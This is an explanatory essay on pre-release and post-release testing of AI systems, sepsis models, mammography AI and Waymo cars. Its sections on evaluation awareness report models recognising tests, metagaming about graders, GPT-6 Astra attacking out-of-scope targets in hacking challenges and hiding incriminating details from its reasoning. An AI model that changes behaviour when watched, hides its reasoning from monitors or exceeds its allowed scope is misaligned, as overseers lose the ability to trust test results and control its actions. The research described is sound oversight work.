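A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because people have different conversations with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / forecast).

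The first ratio reflects differences in the environment, such as the software that runs the model and the way its tools respond, because both rates come from the same model and mix of conversations. The second reflects the change in conversations, because the model and environment are the same. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay on new conversations gives 15 and the real rate is 45. The environment then accounts for a factor of 3 (45/15) and the conversations for a factor of 1.5 (15/10), which multiply to the full error of 4.5. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the errors partly cancel.

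For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Measuring how much the fix helped will require forecasts for a later model.

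The second ratio also provides some evidence about users' reactions, which replay leaves out. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, people had responded to GPT-5.4's earlier answers, but in the conversations used for the forecast, they had responded to GPT-5.2's. Since this ratio never exceeded about 2.5, the missing reactions probably didn't cause the largest errors. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts either. However, both findings concern two fairly similar models. Kirk and colleagues found that flattery between people and models can build up over a conversation, and a model with a new tendency of that kind might change its users' behaviour much more.

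Testers can look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model, whose real rates they already know. Replay gave a harassment rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56.0, and forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Scaling that forecast up by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But correcting the sexual-content forecast in the same way would have lowered it from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110. The bias therefore isn't stable enough for this correction to work every time.

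The forecasts also depend on which old conversations are replayed. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation arose because OpenAI changed the models' instructions after release. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

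### Finding a fault that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking was a new misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a replay of that release and conclude that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. They know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. One success is limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, especially since calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1.

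For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of behaviour. To calculate how common a missed behaviour could be, the researchers assumed that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower from the same number of conversations, but only if the audit catches every case.

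### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or just differently. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it to label each one as real use or a test. One monitor checked the reasoning that the model writes before it answers for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it misbehaves. Another looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

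| Measure | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Replay closely matches real use in the first row largely because the researchers replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. Each replayed conversation therefore differed from the real one only in its last answer. Reusing real conversations is also the method's main advantage, because testers don't have to write convincing imitations of users' messages.

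### Why being detectable isn't enough

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its label therefore shows that a conversation resembles a test, but not that the model considered this while answering, because the researchers asked a separate copy of the model.

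Fifteen of the alignment tests look for scheming, such as secretly sabotaging a task. The detector labelled nearly every run of each as a test, but in eight of the tests the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. Most of the 27% in the table comes from one large test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, where the reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 44% of runs.

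A model that writes "this may be a test" might have acted the same way without that thought. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, testers need to vary the clues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same, then compare what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, but a detection rate of 100% can't be used to estimate how large that influence is.

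The effect can also go in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly believes this, the tests make the model seem more dangerous than it is, but the institute has not yet established whether that is the case.

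### Newer models show more awareness

A model's awareness of being tested can rise during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work with OpenAI, describes an experimental training run in which it rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had found stated awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given so much awareness and so little time for testing.

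Replay produced lower rates, but they no longer matched those in real use as closely. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a serious misalignment flag | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Runs in which the reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

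A serious flag means an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The drop from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the original runs of these tasks, models showed awareness only 0.76% of the time, but those runs came from a mix of models, so it is unclear how much of Astra's 9.6% came from flaws in the replay and how much from Astra being more suspicious everywhere. Measuring awareness in Astra's own real tasks would help separate the two.

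OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is sensible, but it excludes only awareness that a model writes down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating details in it.

The trend continued in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He argues that, unless something changes, people should assume that future Astra models will always be aware of tests. His claim goes further than the evidence, since awareness varies so much between tests, but it would be risky to assume that a model is unaware because it doesn't mention being tested.

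### Simulated tool responses

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent might make hundreds of calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and the files have usually changed since the original conversation. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the very harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

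- the original run, so that it can return the same result when the new model makes the same call
- a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, in which it can run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- access to network services that lets it read information but not change anything.

To measure realism, a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real run with a simulated run of the same task and tried to pick the real one. Without this help, the judge wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is far above the win rates of Ahlqvist and colleagues' improved audits, though those came from a different judge.

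A better judge might still tell the runs apart. In the later test with GPT-6 Astra, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated runs won 42.6% of the time. The average may also be unrepresentative of the hardest cases. The original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, so the simulation may be least realistic when the new model does something unexpected.

A more useful test is whether the simulated tools lead to the right rates of misbehaviour. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rate of each kind of misbehaviour was similar to the real one, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the error bars. This supports using the simulator for a model that behaves much like the original, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator works for a new model.

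### Using public conversations instead

Outside auditors don't have access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the anonymised chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three newer models.

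Estimates from replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models had the lower real rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat could therefore help an auditor find large differences between models, but it would often be wrong about small ones.

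Auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These models and the ones in the original chats all came from OpenAI. The researchers say it is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for another company's models, and they did not test it on agents that use tools.

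### What the check after release can miss

The ChatGPT study left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they create a coverage error. For example, people may well use temporary chats for more sensitive subjects. Comparing the forecasts with real rates can't reveal this error, because the real rates come from the same filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic.

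The check can miss grader errors in the same way. If a grader misses half of all harassment, it will halve both the forecast and the measured real rate, and the two will still agree. The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's reasoning, so they will miss more if newer models reveal less in it. Having people review a random sample of answers, including ones the graders passed, would give a separate estimate of how much the graders miss.

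Old conversations are also a poor guide to new uses. If a company gives its chatbot access to people's bank accounts, users will ask it to move money, and no earlier conversation will contain such a request. The GPT-5 models were similar enough for old conversations to predict their behaviour fairly well, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a big change in what a model can do.

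Replays also can't reliably measure very rare harms, because too few cases appear in the sample. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that sends a million messages a day would produce five cases daily. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a million replays. Testers could replay more of the risky conversations and reweight the results, as in importance sampling, but that works only if the old conversations include the kind of request that triggers the failure.

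## What do real-world trials reveal that earlier tests missed?

Stored records, simulators and replayed conversations all replace some part of real use. To test without replacing anything, builders have to run the system on live cases. They usually do this in stages, so that a fault affects few people before someone notices it.

| Stage | How it works | What it can detect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
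| External validation | The finished model runs on records from another place or a later time | Accuracy lost through distribution shift | Faults in live data, people's reactions |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases, but the people who act never see its output | Missing, late or mislabelled live data | People's reactions |
| Supervised or limited release | People use the output at a few sites, with someone ready to step in | Output that users ignore or misread, extra workload, common failures | Rare failures, and what would have happened without the system |
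| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | Its average effect on outcomes, including people's reactions | Very rare harms, and later versions of the system |

Suppose a sepsis model uses a patient's white-cell count. The stored records label each result with the time a nurse drew the blood, say 1:00, but in live use the laboratory doesn't return the result until 2:10. A test on the records would overstate the model's warning time by 70 minutes, and an external validation would repeat the error if the second hospital stores its results in the same way. A silent trial would reveal the error quickly, because the model would have to wait for the laboratory to return the result.

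Hiding the model's output from doctors also prevents it from changing the outcomes used to score the model. Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. If doctors see the flags and treat 20 of those patients so early that they never meet the definition of sepsis, the records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity will appear to be 50% instead of 60%, and the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented will count as false alarms. In a silent trial, the records show the true 60% because nobody acts on the flags, but the hospital doesn't learn whether doctors would have acted on them.

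### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital with a clinical definition of sepsis.

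Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it, figures that *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also cites. A nurse would therefore have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, reports about 109 alerts per true case, which is much higher because one patient can set off many alerts.

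Testing a model at one hospital can't establish how well it works everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of the first Epic model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model may therefore have been useful at some hospitals and useless at others, and a hospital that relied on Epic's figures couldn't tell whether the model worked there.

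The model's design may explain part of the gap. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Like the blood-test orders in the earlier example, antibiotics often reflect a suspicion that doctors already have, so doctors learn little from an alert that comes afterward.

### Its replacement at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

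The study followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched to the new model. The new model then triggered the alerts while the old one kept running silently. The researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the new model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
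| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic found in its own tests. The old model, which ran silently on the same visits, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its flags were correct at the same sensitivity. Running both models at once is much fairer than comparing the new results with those from 2021, because both models had the same patients, staff and laboratory delays.

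All four hospital systems had already adjusted the new model to their own records, so this tested it on later patients but not at unfamiliar hospitals. The thresholds show why hospitals need to make this adjustment. Michigan had to use a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have flagged fewer than 60% there.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded people who already had sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If the Michigan patients count as missed, the sensitivity there falls to 0.699 × 60%, or about 42%. An early-warning model can hardly predict an illness that has already begun, but a hospital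 manager needs the 42% figure to know what share of all septic patients the system will flag.

Doctors also need to know when to act. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. Staff who responded to every such score would make 24 to 69 checks to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. The researchers also simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, which would reduce the workload but might hide a later deterioration.

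### What live alerts do to the measurements

The new model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. That lead time could be valuable, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

But doctors were seeing the alerts. If a doctor ordered antibiotics two hours after an alert, those two hours count as early warning, even if the doctor would have ordered them at the same time without it. Alerts can also affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. A patient counts as a case only if staff order both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs are failing, so an alert that prompts those orders can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case, and the alert is then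 scored as correct. The old model did not have this advantage, but sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

None of these figures shows whether the alerts helped patients. A hospital could compare deaths before and after installing the model, but new staff or a mild flu season could also change the death rate. A large randomized trial deals with this problem because such factors affect the groups with and without the model about equally.

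### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the system's output, so the trial tested the whole procedure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main results in *The Lancet*.

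| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The result in the third row is the hardest to estimate from stored scans. A cancer that appears between screenings is often one that radiologists missed. A builder testing on old scans can count how many of those cancers the software marks, but can't know whether a radiologist would have believed the marks. In the trial, radiologists using the software found more cancers with about 44% less reading work, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

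The evidence that AI reduces the number of cancers appearing between screenings is weak. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be as much as 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not much worse, and it did. Finding out whether it reduces deaths would take far more women and years. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

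People's reactions to a system can also remove its benefit. The randomised trial of medical chatbots with members of the public found no advantage over people's usual sources, although the models did well when tested without users.

### A software fix for school buses

A self-driving car company can't assign children to streets with and without its cars, so it relies more on releasing the cars gradually and monitoring the results. US law generally requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on before these signals ended.

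In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo tells the US road-safety regulator that the fault came from a software release dated August 20. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions, and the software in some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the school bus's way and should move. The update made earlier miles poor evidence of how the cars would behave, since neither the feature nor the prediction software had caused this behaviour before.

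Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went on. In October, engineers found the cause and wrote a fix, which Waymo installed on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. In December it filed a recall, listing 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The recall report says only that the fix followed "successful validation". The public record does not show which simulations or track tests Waymo ran first, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests left out the situations that later caused problems or included them but produced the wrong result.

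In a letter of November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place, but they are weak evidence against the fix because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

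A school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered buses and a car park to Waymo for further tests. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district supplied seven buses from different makers and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said another two or three violations occurred after the session, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

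A session like this uses a real bus with working lights and a stop arm, which removes the reality gap for the bus, but it is much too short to measure a rare failure. Suppose Waymo's cars in Austin met 50 stopped school buses each school day. The 1.5 violations a week would then be 0.6% of encounters, and even the unrepaired software would have about a 55% chance of completing 100 encounters without a violation.

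The setting also matters, because the original fault appeared when a car classified itself as blocking a priority vehicle, which probably happens more often on a busy street than in a car park. If the session used only parked buses and little other traffic, it may never have created those conditions, however many times the cars stopped correctly.

### The remote agent's answer

One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus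 while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly, and the failure came from the remote agent who was supposed to make it safer. A simulation in which remote staff always give the right answer would have missed this, just as giving the model car the true obstacle positions hid its perception failures. To test the whole system, Waymo would need to send real agents the same pictures under the same time pressure and measure how often they answer wrongly. If agents are wrong on 1 bus in 200 and the cars ask them about 1,000 buses a month, they will give five wrong answers a month on average, even if the driving software is flawless.

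### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

That shows the violations continued, but not that they became more frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months and 15 in the following twelve, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.25. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

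Austin's total rose by five between November 20 and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, we would expect an increase of between seven and eight. If the rate hadn't changed, an increase of five or fewer would still happen about a quarter of the time, so the early data provide little evidence that the fix helped.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, and the cameras on Austin's buses kept recording as before, it is good evidence that something eventually worked, because at one violation a week there would have been about 20 in the roughly 20 weeks of school since then. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue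 a ticket, so some violations could have gone uncited.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo had a similar series of problems on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet handled planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had updated the software in every car by June 29.

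Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. According to the recall notice, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo released an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The recall it filed on November 19 covers 4,488 cars and did not yet have a software remedy.

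The spring and autumn cases may have had different causes. A map can include a planned closure but not cones that a crew put out an hour ago, and a car may recognise a sign but misread a gap between cones. A fix that passes a rerun of the recorded incidents may therefore not work in other versions of the same situation. The freeway ban avoids all of them by narrowing the operational domain, but it makes trips slower.

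A second recall on the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this on November 6. A library of hand signals would be a poor test for this fault, because the car has to retain an instruction after it loses sight of the officer.

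### A good average with a recurring failure

These incidents took place in a fleet with a strong crash record. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined driverless miles up to January 2025 and matched the human benchmarks by vehicle type, road type and area. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag-deployment crashes and serious-injury crashes. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the injury-crash rate was 96% lower, with an interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

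Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the regulator, and the independent study described earlier also found far fewer crashes. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a later Waymo claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. But the peer-reviewed data end before the August 2025 software release, so they don't cover that version.

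Even up-to-date crash statistics would hardly reflect the school-bus fault. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, they would have driven about 18 million miles in the roughly nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix, with one citation for every 1.5 million miles. If one illegal pass in 100 injured a child, the fault would cause one injury every 150 million miles, which is about half a percent of the independent study's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles.

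Human drivers illegally pass school buses too. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. But Waymo also has far fewer cars on the road, so these counts don't show whether its cars are better or worse than human drivers at stopping for buses. A fair comparison needs the share of encounters with a stopped school bus that end in an illegal pass, both for Waymo's cars and for everyone else. The bus cameras can supply the number of passes, but the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and waited is only in Waymo's driving logs.

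## When can a simulator count as evidence?

A simulator can be accurate enough for one decision and misleading for another, so nobody can certify it as accurate in general. A credibility assessment checks whether it is accurate enough for one stated use. Setting the standard of accuracy before seeing the results matters, because a team that sets it afterwards can usually find one that its simulator meets.

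1. State the real-world question that the simulator will help to answer.
2. State how far the answer will depend on the simulator and what harm a wrong answer could do.
3. Set the largest error that the decision can tolerate.
4. Check that the program solves its own equations correctly (verification).
5. Compare its outputs with measurements that nobody used to tune it (validation).
6. Calculate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs.
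7. Judge whether the comparison covers the conditions of the intended use.

### A braking test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether the car in the earlier braking example can stop from any speed up to 14 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. It plans to run 10,000 variations in simulation and only a few dozen on a track, so the decision will depend almost entirely on the simulator. A wrong pass could kill someone.

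The company decides in advance that the simulated stopping distance in each condition may be at most 0.5 metres shorter than the real average, and that the whole 95% interval for the difference must lie below that limit. It sets no limit on how much the simulator may overstate stopping distances, because that error wastes time but doesn't cause the company to miss a collision.

The engineers check the code first. For constant braking at 8 metres per second squared from top speed, the simulator should reproduce the 12.25 metres calculated earlier. If it moves the car forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, it will overstate the distance by about 0.7 metres, because the real car slows during each step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error falls to 0.07 metres. Track tests might not reveal this mistake, since someone could have cancelled it out by making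 the simulated brakes too strong.

The engineers then drive one car ten times in each of four conditions. The invented results below give the distance in metres from the moment the pedestrian appears.

| Condition | Simulated | Measured average | Standard deviation between runs | Simulator too short by (95% interval) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 8 m/s | 8.00 | 8.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.19) | Yes |
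| Dry, 11 m/s | 13.06 | 13.21 | 0.3 | 0.15 (−0.06 to 0.36) | Yes |
| Dry, 14 m/s | 19.25 | 19.55 | 0.4 | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) | Unresolved |
| Wet, 12 m/s | 18.00 | 20.30 | 0.5 | 2.30 (1.94 to 2.66) | No |

Each interval is the difference ± 2.26 × s/√10, where s is the standard deviation. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of s. In the third row, if the average and spread stayed the same, 30 more runs would narrow the interval to about 0.17 to 0.43, and the simulator would pass.

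On the wet road, the simulated car stops two metres before the pedestrian, while the real one on average doesn't stop in time. The company could adjust its tyre model until it matches the wet results, but it would then need new wet runs to check the adjusted model, because it would have used the old ones for tuning.

All the track runs used the same car, tyres and load. Suppose that across the fleet, the standard deviation is 0.3 metres per second squared for deceleration on dry roads and 0.02 seconds for the brakes' delay. At 14 metres per second, a change of one standard deviation in deceleration changes the stopping distance by about 14²/(2 × 8²) × 0.3 = 0.46 metres, and the same change in delay changes it by 14 × 0.02 = 0.28 metres. The combined standard deviation is √(0.46² + 0.28²) = 0.54 metres, so covering 95% of cars takes a margin of 1.645 × 0.54 = 0.89 metres. The engineers add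 the 0.43 metres by which the simulator might still underestimate the stopping distance, for a total of about 1.3 metres.

A simulated car that stops in 19.25 metres, 0.75 metres before the pedestrian, therefore doesn't count as a pass, and the company has to test that case on the track. When an error could kill someone, a margin that covers 95% of cars may not be enough. Covering 99.9% would raise the margin to about 2.1 metres, but only if the variation between cars follows a bell curve far into its tails.

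Finally, the engineers compare the track conditions with the 10,000 planned variations. Their measurements support using the simulator for speeds of 8 to 14 metres per second on a dry, level road in daylight with an adult-sized dummy, but not for a child at dusk. If the simulator gives the driving software the pedestrian's exact position, it provides no evidence about how well the software detects pedestrians.

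### Rare failures behind a matching average

Suppose that in one stop in 10,000, the real car's brakes respond half a second late, which adds 7 metres at top speed. This raises the average stopping distance by 0.7 millimetres. Forty track runs would have about a 0.4% chance of including a late response, so a simulator that leaves out this fault could match the track data perfectly. It would predict no collisions from late braking, however many times the company ran it. The company would need about 30,000 real stops for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

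Matching the ordinary spread of results isn't enough either, because two distributions can agree on nearly all cases and differ enormously in the extremes. This is why Chen and colleagues' simulated drivers crashed far too rarely when their random deviations followed a bell curve.

Engineers can validate the simulation of a rare failure in two parts. They can cause the late response deliberately on a track and check that the simulated car stops in the same place as the real one, which takes only a few dozen runs. They can then estimate how often the fault happens from laboratory tests of the brakes or from records of cars in use. This works well for known faults, but it can't validate the simulator for a fault that nobody has thought of.

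### Right ranking, wrong error rate

Simulated tests can also identify the best of several systems while overstating how well all of them perform. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example from supply chains. The Amazon researchers trained several methods in simulation to predict how much stock would arrive at a large retailer. They then measured each method's average percentage error on simulated and on real deliveries.

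| Method | Error in simulation | Real error, normal operation | Real error, with a 20% lower target for arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a summary of the mix of products | 6.3–7.3% | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Predicts each product separately | 6.6–8.8% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Uses only overall totals | 8.6–10.7% | 22.8% | 18.1% |

The ranges cover forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead. The simulator ranked the three methods correctly, but a manager who planned for the best method's simulated error of about 7% would have faced real errors of 11% to 15%, possibly because real deliveries contain disturbances that the simulator leaves out. If these disturbances affect every method about equally, they raise all the errors without changing the ranking.

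Even the order of the methods isn't fully reliable. In simulation, the confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap. Another comparison with real data from the same deployment left out the winning method, and the other two changed places. The method that used only totals had errors of 9.4% to 15.3%, and the one that predicted each product separately had errors of 16.4% to 20.1%. Wang and colleagues recommend simulation for choosing among types of forecasting method, which seems reasonable when one type clearly leads.

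### The FDA's guidance for medical devices

The procedure in the braking example resembles the one in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which the agency finalized in November 2023. The document builds on V&V 40, a 2018 medical device standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that ties the amount of evidence to the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

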